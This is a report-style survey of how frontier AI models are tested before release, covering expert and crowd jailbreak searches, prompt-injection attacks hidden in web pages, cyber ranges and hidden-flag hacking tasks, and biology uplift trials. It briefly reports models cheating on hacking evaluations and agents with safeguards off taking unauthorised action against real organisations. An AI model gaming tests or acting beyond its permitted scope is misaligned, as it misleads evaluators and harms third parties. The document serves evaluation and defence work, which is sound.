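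Deployment simulation is the best available remedy for unrealistic prompts, but it depends on a store of real conversations that only the developer holds. An outside team could check the method or run it under supervision. Without the developer's cooperation, the team must invent prompts and guess how closely they resemble real use.

### Safeguard tests as a search measured in effort

When AISI's staff test safeguards, they look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the safeguards for many different prohibited requests. They found one in every system they tested, so the informative result is how long they took to find it. The table draws on UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, and the OpenAI system card that summarises AISI's work on GPT-5.6.

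| System tested | Prohibited requests | Expert time to a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| A leading model, 2024–2025 | Biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| A leading model released six months later | Biological misuse | More than 7 hours |
| GPT-5.5, 2026 | Hacking | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6, 2026 | Hacking | Often within hours, in every round of testing |

The fortyfold increase mentioned earlier comes from the first two rows. The ten-minute result was so quick because the testers could reuse a weakness that was already public, while for the later model they had to develop something new. Hours are also a limited measure because they reflect only the time needed to find a jailbreak first, and once somebody publishes it, everyone else can copy it in minutes.

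The 2026 rows concern hacking and the earlier rows concern biology, which developers have defended most heavily, so the difference between them doesn't show that progress has stopped. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by Xander Davies of AISI, the same model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Some models answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak. Safeguards are even weaker on models that anyone can download, because users can easily remove the refusals and turn off the monitoring.

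When AISI tested GPT-5.6, it also had information that a criminal would lack. It could read the exact wording of the policies and the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and it could see immediately whether a filter had flagged an attempt. A criminal might therefore need much longer than a few hours. But criminals have no release date to meet, and thousands of people can try at once.

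*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), from the non-profit research organisation FAR.AI, estimates the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimates differed more than a hundredfold. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000. An advantage of measuring effort in money rather than hours is that readers can compare the figure with what a particular kind of attacker could afford.

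### What a failed search is worth

One successful jailbreak proves that a system's safeguards can be beaten, however many other attempts fail. But UK AISI notes that a model's willingness to answer does not show that the answer is accurate or that a novice could use it. The evidence also goes out of date when the developer changes the system. OpenAI updated its safeguards several times after AISI jailbroke GPT-5.5, and AISI was unable to verify the final version.

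A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence, and its strength depends on how thorough the search was. Suppose testers start out thinking it 95% likely that an expert could break a new model's safeguards, a reasonable estimate given AISI's record. If their search would find an existing jailbreak 90% of the time, finding nothing lowers that probability to about 66%. If it would find one only half the time, the probability falls only to about 90%. Testers rarely know which detection rate is closer to their own, because nobody can count the jailbreaks that every search missed.

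In tests of GPT-5.6, two searches of the same system produced very different results. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. The best attack solved 10% of a set of hacking tasks at first, and none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. AISI's testers still found new jailbreaks in every round and expected further work to turn up similar ones, so the automated search had evidently not covered the areas where they looked.

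FAR.AI's and AISI's findings on GPT-5.6 Sol can both be right, though they appear to conflict. FAR.AI stated a price below which its own attacks had failed, while AISI had privileged access. By launch, OpenAI had also worked to fix the particular jailbreaks AISI reported, so FAR.AI may have tested a better-defended system. A reader who saw only FAR.AI's result might easily have concluded that the model was secure.

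Four private red-teaming firms tested GPT-6 Astra and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, even though they could see which safeguard had blocked each attempt and so were most likely better informed than an ordinary attacker. OpenAI's internal team did find new jailbreaks that produced help with developing attacks, and the company then took measures against them. The two results aren't perfectly comparable, since the firms' jailbreaks had to meet a set standard of severity and the system card does not apply the same standard to the internal ones. But the internal team could read the model's reasoning and the safeguard policies, which probably explains part of the difference.

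Some weaknesses are found only after release. Amazon researchers found a jailbreak in Claude Fable 5 shortly after its launch, according to CybersecAsia's *New AI jailbreak techniques expose limits of safety defenses, prompt industry response*. The US Commerce Department responded with export controls that led to a temporary worldwide shutdown of the model. Anthropic restored it with an updated filter that, by the company's account, stops that attack more than 99% of the time. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* describes what seems to be the same case as an alleged "narrow" jailbreak, meaning one that worked for a limited type of request. A pre-release search for universal jailbreaks could easily miss a narrow one, because testers looking for a single method that works for all types of request have less reason to try every small variation.

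### Wider searches

More hours from the same few experts may add little if they think alike. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) repeats three criticisms of developers' own red teams: they are too close to the product, they work from the company's list of harms instead of one that users might write, and their members are too similar. A small outside team can have the last two faults as well, particularly if the developer tells it what to look for.

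Kennedy and colleagues describe three much broader exercises from late 2024, organised by the non-profit Humane Intelligence with public bodies. The first, held online with NIST, was open to any adult living in the United States, and 457 people enrolled. Participants tried to make a meal planner give harmful advice about food, a travel adviser invent facts, and a film guide reveal spoilers. For the second, held at a security conference, the organisers picked testers from the 30 highest scorers to attack office software submitted by four companies. In the third, run with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, people from nine countries looked for cultural bias in their own languages.

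These exercises covered harms that a small team of security specialists probably would not have tested for and, in the Singapore case, might not have recognised. A tester who doesn't know the local history won't recognise an insult that depends on it. The Singapore exercise also produced data for new standard tests. Kennedy and colleagues do not compare the crowds' findings with those of a small expert team working on the same models. Their paper therefore supports the claim that crowds search more widely, but it doesn't show how much crowds find that experts would have missed.

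Large numbers of testers have a clearer advantage in gathering statistics. UK AISI and the security company Gray Swan ran a public competition in which people attacked AI agents, producing enough attacks to compare many models at once. UK AISI found that differences in the models' general ability accounted for only about 10% of the differences in their resistance to attack, so nobody can assume that a more capable model is safer. A few experts spending hours on each model would struggle to collect enough attacks to establish how weak that relationship is.

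Developers can also reuse the attacks from such contests. Gray Swan tested OpenAI's models on 1,810 attacks selected from its public arenas. These attacks hide instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as a web page. With 15 attempts at each scenario, they had an estimated success rate of 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% against GPT-6 Astra. Like any test that uses a fixed collection, this one covers only methods that people had already invented.

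The people who build these prompt collections decide in advance which failures the tests can reveal. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 practitioners who create or use such collections, and concluded that the practitioners' ideas of risk tend to leave out the setting, the type of interaction and the particular user. Most collections are in English. They also define harm differently. One widely used set relies on what human raters judged harmful, while another counts whatever breaks the model's own safety rules. Many of the risks raised in the interviews arise over several turns of conversation, or between languages and cultures, so a list of single English prompts will not reveal them however many times a tester runs it.

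## Hacking ability

Hacking ability meets most of the conditions that make a harm testable before release. Testers can build a computer network just for the test and let a model attack it. The model either obtains the protected data or doesn't, so success is easy to judge. An attack that would take a human expert days may take a model only hours.

AISI has tested models' hacking ability since 2023. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, its staff began by questioning chatbots, moved on to small practical tasks, and then built whole simulated networks to keep pace with the models.

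### From hidden flags to a time horizon

In the small practical tasks, which security professionals call "capture the flag", the model must exploit a weakness in the target system to read a hidden string of characters, the flag. The model gets the tools it needs and works without human help. AISI has 96 such tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The easiest would suit a data analyst who knows little about security, and the hardest typically require ten or more years' experience. The tasks include breaking into websites, defeating weak encryption, and reverse engineering, which means working out how a program functions without its original code.

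A success rate on these tasks means little to anyone who hasn't seen them. AISI therefore converts the results into a time horizon, by a method that AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes:

1. Find out how long each task takes a human expert. AISI timed experts on more than a third of its tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest.
2. Run a model on every task and record how often it succeeds.
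3. Fit a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time.
4. Read off the length of task at which the curve passes through 80%. This is the model's 80% time horizon.

AISI uses a logistic curve, which in its simplest form is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b ln t))

Here t is the human time, a reflects the model's general ability, and b determines how quickly its success falls off as tasks get longer. Setting P to 0.8 gives the horizon:

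ln t = (a − ln 4) / b

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. This means AISI would expect it to succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble those in AISI's collection and the model can use up to 2.5 million tokens on each. Tokens are the pieces of text, often words or parts of words, that a model reads and writes.

AISI measures the pace of progress by fitting an exponential curve to the horizon of the best model available at each date. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon doubled every 8 months, or grew about 2.8-fold in a year. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth in a year, for the period since reasoning models appeared in late 2024.

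The February figure doesn't depend on any one model. When AISI left out each model in turn, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's data on software engineering tasks give a doubling time of 4.2 months for roughly the same period. This agreement is reassuring, although both organisations use the same general method and test many of the same companies' models.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview then beat the trend by a wide margin. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations. In May, AISI could not tell whether the two models' results were an isolated jump or the start of faster growth.

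### When models outgrow the tasks

AISI also could not measure exactly how large a jump the two models had made, because they failed almost none of its tasks. Only six of the tasks take a human eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same for five of them, and for the sixth once AISI lifted the token limit.

Testers can estimate a model's time horizon only if it fails some tasks. If it succeeds at tasks of every length, the curve never drops to 80%, and b cannot be estimated from the data. The true horizon might then be 15 hours or 150. Testers call such a test saturated. AISI also had the fewest timed human attempts for the six long tasks, so the estimates were least reliable for the best models.

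Saturation can also make unequal models look equal. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that people first compared Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 on tests where both scored close to the maximum. Some of these people had also tested an early version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good as GPT-5.5. Later, harder tests showed that the version Anthropic had given to its partners was much better than GPT-5.5 at attacking known weaknesses.

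### Elicitation and lower bounds

AISI kept its limit of 2.5 million tokens so that it could compare new models with old ones. Also, without the limit, the best models succeeded too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. AISI knew that the limit made its measurement too low.

Elicitation includes both the token budget and the scaffold, which is the software around a model that lets it run commands and keep track of its work. UK AISI found that in late 2024, the best scaffolds built by outsiders raised success on a standard set of software engineering tasks by almost 40% over a minimal scaffold. But AISI has studied the token budget most closely, and it has a large effect on hacking scores.

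AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes experiments it ran with the testing company Irregular. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens and might solve 30% with 50 million, a gain of about five points per doubling. A tester who stopped at 2 million tokens would conclude that the model had very little hacking ability.

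Larger budgets help most with long tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the human time for 289 hacking and software tasks with the fewest tokens that any model needed to solve them. A task that takes a person a minute costs a model thousands of tokens, an hour's work costs millions, and a week's work runs into billions. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and those are the tasks that determine the horizon. When AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the best models' estimated horizon rose from about 2 hours to about 14. (In May the longest task in the collection took 12 hours, so the higher figure is probably an extrapolation.)

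The token limit also affects how fast progress appears to be, because newer models make better use of a high limit. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the horizon doubled every four months at the lower limit, it would double every two and a half months at the higher one. The figure of 4.7 months therefore partly reflects AISI's choice of limit.

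A failed attempt shows only that the model couldn't do the task with the budget, tools and instructions it was given. If the success rate is still climbing when testers stop, the score is a lower bound on what the model could achieve. At 50 million tokens, AISI's attempts cost about $10 on average and less than $60 at most, so an attacker with very little money could afford at least that many tokens. AISI now tests models at several budgets and is trying to define the smallest budget beyond which a model's capabilities stop growing.

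More spending helps only up to a point. Irregular suggests measuring the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that worked. If twenty attempts at $10 produce four successes, each success costs $50. As the budget per attempt grows, this figure tends to fall at first, then rise once the extra tokens go mainly to attempts that have already gone wrong. The benefit of more spending also depends on the task. On a test of health questions, every model's performance levelled off within its usual budget. AISI suspects that a bigger budget helps most when a model can check its own work, as a hacker can by trying the attack.

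The lower bound applies only to the tasks in the test. A model can score better on those tasks than it would against a real company if the test systems are easier to break into or the model has found an illegitimate shortcut. AISI found some cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. Nobody knows whether underestimates from small budgets and overestimates from easy targets cancel out.

### Cyber ranges

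Hidden-flag tasks test one skill at a time, but a real intruder has to combine dozens of steps across many machines, and an early mistake can ruin the rest. AISI therefore builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where a model can attempt a complete attack.

AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones" imitates a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. AISI estimates that an expert would need 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and has to steal data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that this requires exploring the network, exploiting weaknesses, stealing passwords and moving from machine to machine. The attack has 32 steps in nine groups, so AISI can measure both partial progress and complete success. Each attempt may use up to 100 million tokens, and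 no model has finished when limited to fewer than 30 million.

Mythos Preview was the first model to reach the end. On average it completed 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best at the time. It failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure is little evidence of how well it can hack industrial systems. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed both ranges a few weeks later. AISI has since built harder ranges, the hardest so far being "Zero Energy", in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises organisations on cyber defence.

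| Range | Model | Reported in 2026 | Complete successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | April | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December | 11 of 11 |
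| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 12 of 12 |

Ten attempts are too few to detect small differences. Two models that each succeed 45% of the time would differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of comparisons of ten attempts each. The rise from 3 to 6 successes on The Last Ones could therefore be luck. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, is better evidence that it had improved.

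### Zero Energy

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports results on the hardest range. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no planted route for the attacker to find, and its network has stronger security controls. Both Astra models still broke in on every completed attempt, by routes that AISI had not intended. A fault in the test equipment kept GPT-6 Astra from completing a twelfth attempt, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

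GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest attack took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Thesis9 cautions that AISI had switched off the model's safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching the network, and an error in the setup gave the model a head start. Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI had expected the range to resist models "for a lot longer".

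The reasoning behind the rule of three also gives a lower bound on the success rate when every attempt succeeds. If a model's true success rate were p, the chance of twelve successes in a row would be p¹², which falls to 5% when p is about 0.78. GPT-6.2 Astra can therefore probably break into Zero Energy's network at least 78% of the time. But repeating an attack on one network is like repeating one prompt, so these twelve successes are weak evidence of how the model would do against a company with a different network layout.

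The results also show that a hard test stays useful only briefly. Zero Energy was too hard for GPT-5.6 Sol and too easy for both Astra models. Testers can conclude from it that ability rose sharply between the two generations, but not which Astra model is the better hacker or how much harder a network would have to be to stop either one.

### Networks that fight back

None of these ranges had people defending it. In a real company, security staff or automated systems may notice an intruder, cut off the machine it is using and change the stolen passwords. The Last Ones also had no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model did not need to avoid detection. In April, AISI concluded from Mythos Preview's success only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks it already had access to.

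*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes experiments in which a second AI model defends the network against an AI attacker. With no defender, Claude Opus 4.6 took over 11 of 13 machines in 4 hours and 11 minutes in one session, but only 6 in about 5 hours in another. In one session with a defender, the attacker still won, but it needed more than 12 hours and fully controlled only 6 machines. In another defended session, it took over 11 machines in 4 hours and 45 minutes, only 34 minutes longer than in the faster undefended session.

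The experiments had too few sessions, with outcomes too varied, to establish how much an AI defender helps. They do show that outsiders can put a defender in a test network before a model's release, and that the obstacle is the effort this takes. AISI has said it plans to use ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to intrusions.

### The price of harder tests

Running the tests is cheap by industry standards. Five attempts at each of AISI's 96 hidden-flag tasks, at $10 an attempt, would cost about $4,800 per model. Building tasks that the best models can't already solve is much more expensive.

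A model may have read about any published vulnerability during its training. A more demanding test would use zero-days, flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. EquiStamp, a company that tests AI models, was asked for a version of a popular hacking test built on zero-days. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that one zero-day can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that he would have to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments. ExploitBench, a public test of models' ability to attack known flaws, has 41 tasks. At those prices, the flaws alone for a zero-day test of the same size would cost about $2 million to $4 million, and each flaw would lose its value once the software's maker fixed it.

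One leading AI company told Canal not to worry, because its model could search the open internet for new flaws by itself. That would save the purchase price but aim a powerful hacking system at software whose owners had not agreed to the test. In AISI's hacking tests, agents with internet access and their safeguards turned off have already taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

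Even well-funded companies are short of usable tests. Cisco built its own because it had no better way to measure its new security models. Amin Karbasi, its chief AI scientist, told Axios that if every model scores 95% on a test, developers may be training their models on it.

### Did the tests overstate Mythos?

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it called the model's hacking skills a leap and started Project Glasswing, a programme to let selected organisations use the model to secure their software. Sceptics suspected Anthropic was exaggerating. In June 2026 Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and separated two abilities that the announcement had combined. An attacker needs both vulnerability discovery, which means finding a weakness in software, and exploit development, which means turning a known weakness into a working attack.

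The evidence is strong for exploit development. Epoch AI merged about fifteen tests into one index and found Mythos Preview roughly 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5). The index includes AISI's hidden-flag tasks and ranges, so it doesn't check AISI's results independently, but it also includes several tests that others built and ran.

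Epoch AI found no unsaturated test of how well models find vulnerabilities in source code, so it used records of vulnerabilities that organisations had found. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities exceeded the 2025 average by 142% in April and 262% in May. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, reported that models like Mythos Preview had done the equivalent of a year's security testing in under three weeks.

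Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview. If organisations had spent as much on searching with older models, they might have found many of the same flaws. The start-up AISLE claims that even some small, freely downloadable models can recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. This only partly weakens Anthropic's claim, because recognising a flaw in code that someone has already selected is easier than finding it among millions of lines.

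Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Curl's code is among the most heavily checked in the world, and its developers had reportedly already used several other AI scanners. Its lead developer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found problems better than those earlier tools. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that AI was already very good at finding vulnerabilities, but curl might also have had few flaws left to find. In either case, results from one exceptionally clean program can't show how much better the model would do on ordinary code.

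Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's abilities were more than hype, though its advantage in finding flaws probably lay in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious. Testers could measure the rest of the difference by giving an old and a new model the same budget and the same unexamined code. Nothing about this kind of harm prevents them from doing so before release.

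### Government code

Over a month, staff from nine British government organisations used leading AI models to search their own published code for weaknesses, with help from AISI and the NCSC. The UK Government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* reports 407 findings for £13,000 in tokens, or about £32 each, excluding labour. The staff fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

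One of the critical flaws affected the automated system behind an important digital service. Any outsider could post a specially worded comment on a proposed change to the code, and the system would run part of the comment as a command. An attacker might have used this to steal the system's access keys and approve changes to the code.

According to the case study, a high test score does not necessarily translate into finding and fixing real vulnerabilities. The project shows that models can find them, but not how much the models added, because no comparable team searched the same code with ordinary tools. Some of the 407 were already known and under control.

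The staff got their best results by dividing the work into small stages. One team used a chain of six AI agents, each of which checked and challenged the previous agent's work, and a person reviewed the outcome. With a good setup of this kind, many models at or near the frontier did about equally well at scanning code. AISI's tests rank models under a fixed and fairly simple setup, so a model that ranks a little lower could be just as useful to a well-organised team of attackers.

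### Who can get the ability

A model's hacking ability endangers people only if attackers can use it. For a closed model, which runs on the developer's computers, whether they can depends on how well its safeguards resist jailbreaks. An open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, has no lasting safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies.

In mid-2026 AISI compared two leading open-weight models with older closed ones. On hidden-flag tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. On the cyber ranges, GLM-5.2 matched only Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the hidden-flag tasks, a gap of five months. AISI concluded that open-weight models trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models,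 so the true gap may be somewhat smaller.

The open models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, a 100-million-token attempt at a cyber range cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but an attacker could run it about seventy times for the price of one attempt with Claude.

In July, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested Kimi K3, a newer model from Moonshot AI. CAISI (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts. It got through 17 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, averaged 16 steps, so Kimi K3 fits the range AISI had estimated. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run any program on the target. This is the most serious result, and the best models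 achieved it on about 20 of the 41 tasks. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

The gap between closed and open-weight models gives defenders time to prepare. AISI already had GPT-6 Astra by September 2026, so if the gap stays at 4 to 7 months, anyone may be able to download a model of similar hacking ability by about the spring of 2027. AISI does not claim to know whether the gap will hold, and Mythos Preview and later models have raised the level of ability that open-weight developers must match.

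### What attackers have done so far

By April 2026, tests had shown that a model could attack a weakly defended network on its own, but reported attacks did not surge at once. By September, software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates for months without a comparable rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). In early November, the NCSC's chief executive warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents to come, but experts had still not seen exploitation rise in step with the number of known flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

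Three weeks later the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) attributes the rise to standalone software that lets AI agents carry out attacks. Much of this software was originally written for red-teaming. Attackers combine it with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to closed ones. One such program, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-backed groups use it.

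The timing roughly matches the lag between closed and open models, but that alone doesn't prove that better open models caused the rise. The NCSC gave no count of incidents, and it stressed that none of the weaknesses were new and that a typical attacker could already get the tools the agents used. The agents helped by working faster, searching exhaustively and costing little. This fits an earlier NCSC forecast that AI would increase the number and impact of intrusions up to 2027 by improving existing methods instead of creating new ones.

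So the autumn attacks did not depend on the kind of skill needed to defeat Zero Energy. A moderately capable model that probes ten thousand companies for weaknesses can do more damage than a brilliant one that attacks a single company. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) draws on a year of Anthropic's investigations into real attackers who used AI, and matches their actions to a standard catalogue of hacking techniques. Its results challenge the assumption that an attacker's technical sophistication, or the number of techniques used, shows how dangerous the attacker is. Irregular's proposed measure, cost per success, may therefore predict harm better than the difficulty of the hardest network a model can break into.

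The damage depends just as much on defenders. The NCSC believes that standard precautions would have prevented nearly everything it has seen, and current attack software is noisy enough to detect easily. Testing a model before release can't show how many companies will take those precautions, but it could show whether the model can attack quietly when setting off alarms has consequences. The NCSC warns that future attack software may be built to do this. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, after the model succeeded on a range with no defenders, the agency told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately.

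## Help with biological and chemical weapons

Testers can stage a computer attack safely, but they cannot let anyone build a biological or chemical weapon to find out whether a model helps, so they use substitutes. They ask models scientific questions, give them failed experiments to diagnose, and have specialists grade written plans. They also run uplift studies, either on paper or in a laboratory with harmless materials.

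Even a test that perfectly stood in for the scientific work would measure only part of the risk. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) points out that the risk also depends on who uses the AI, what they intend, and what equipment and materials they can get.

### Questions for models and experts

The cheapest substitute is an exam. UK AISI has private biology and chemistry exams, each with more than 280 open-ended questions on subjects such as experiment design and laboratory technique. People with PhDs or similar experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models first beat the biology experts in early 2024. By 2025 the best model's biology score was about 60% higher than the experts', or roughly 61%.

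Troubleshooting questions, which involve explaining why an experiment went wrong, are closer to practical help. On AISI's biology questions of this kind, experts scored 44% and the best models a little over 80%. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard troubleshooting questions, virologists averaged 22.1% within their own specialties, while Chan and colleagues report 43.8% for the leading model. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of the experts, according to METR (2026). Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 had scored 56% by June 2026.

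A model that scores low on these tests is unlikely to be much help to an attacker, but a high score shows only that the model can help someone who asks the right question. Experts wrote the questions in technical language and included the relevant facts, which a beginner would have to identify alone. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) introduces a test in which AI agents interpret raw data from 100 routine laboratory tasks, because tests built on images chosen for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday work. This makes the questions more realistic, but the test still doesn't involve beginners.

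### Plans that specialists grade

AISI also asks models to write complete protocols, or step-by-step instructions, for laboratory work. An AI grader scores them out of 10, and a score below 5 means something essential is missing. Models began to write feasible protocols in late 2024. AISI checked the scoring by trying out selected protocols in a laboratory, which provides some evidence that the instructions work but doesn't show whether a beginner could follow them.

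Developers also ask panels of specialists how useful a model would be to an attacker. In April 2026 Anthropic had more than a dozen specialists work through attack scenarios with Claude Mythos Preview. They rated its help on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights that few experts could provide). The median rating was 2, meaning the model saves an expert meaningful time, and nobody gave it a 4. Several specialists found that the model helped most in the areas they knew least about. One warned that this may partly be an illusion, because people have trouble recognising errors outside their own field.

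Specialists can also disagree sharply. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, two chemistry experts rated the model's help 3 and another rated it 0.

### Uplift studies on paper

An uplift study has a comparison group that works without AI, whereas a panel can only guess what an attacker would have achieved without the model. Chan and colleagues describe two early uplift studies from 2024 that found little effect. In an OpenAI experiment with 100 participants, GPT-4 improved accuracy slightly at most, and the difference was not statistically significant. The research organisation RAND found no significant difference between attack plans that teams wrote with and without a language model.

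Later studies found larger effects. AISI asked people without a scientific background to write a protocol for a virology procedure. The odds of writing a feasible one were 4.7 times as high for those with AI as for those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so the success rate rose by a smaller factor. If 20% had succeeded without AI, for example, 54% would have succeeded with it, or 2.7 times as many.

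*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested biology novices on eight sets of difficult problems, some with a time limit of up to 13 hours. Ten people with no scientific background alternated between working with and without AI. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one longer task, either with or without AI. AI raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) is an odds ratio; accuracy itself rose about 3.4-fold.

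Novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Most of the test sets also depended on the same ten people, and asking them more questions doesn't show how well other people would do.

AI made no clear difference on one long virology task, where the average score was 58% without it and 53% with it. Zhang and colleagues think this was because they had given everyone the key scientific paper, although an omission in the instructions and some refusals by the models also affected the result. If they are right, much of AI's help on that kind of task comes from finding the right source, and the size of the uplift depends on how good the comparison group's sources are.

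Developers run similar trials with smaller groups. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave PhD-level biologists 16 hours to write a plan for a demanding virology procedure. Graders checked each plan for 18 critical errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical errors, and their plans were significantly better than those of six people who had only the internet. Ten people who used Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6, worse than the 5.6 in an earlier trial of an older model, Opus 4.5. The difference may be due to chance, or to the earlier participants being able to spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three. Nobody produced a complete plan, and Anthropic says even a flawless one would be hard to carry out.

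Anthropic has also tested whether AI can replace rare specialists. In June 2026, six two-person teams, each with a biologist and an AI expert, used Claude Mythos 5 to design a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist in plant disease beat all three teams that had one. Anthropic repeated the exercise in September with five teams and a newer model. This time the teams with specialists did slightly better, though graders could not reliably tell the two groups' work apart.

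If all six teams in June had been equally good, chance would have put two non-specialist teams at the top of a ranking one time in five. Together, the two exercises are consistent with specialists having little advantage when everyone has the model. They are weaker evidence of how much the model helped, because no team worked without it. Expert graders estimated that the June plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, but nobody measured this.

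### A trial in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of novices doing physical laboratory work. The research organisation Active Site ran it over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. It randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models with their safety filters turned off. Participants used harmless materials to work on five tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence. Both groups took safety training and a four-hour course on using AI, but had no other instruction. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

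The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. The table compares the results with two of Zhang and colleagues' written tests.

| Measure | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues: average score, Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Zhang and colleagues: average score, Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| Hong and colleagues: completed all three core laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |
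| Hong and colleagues: succeeded at growing cells, all participants | 55.3% | 68.8% |
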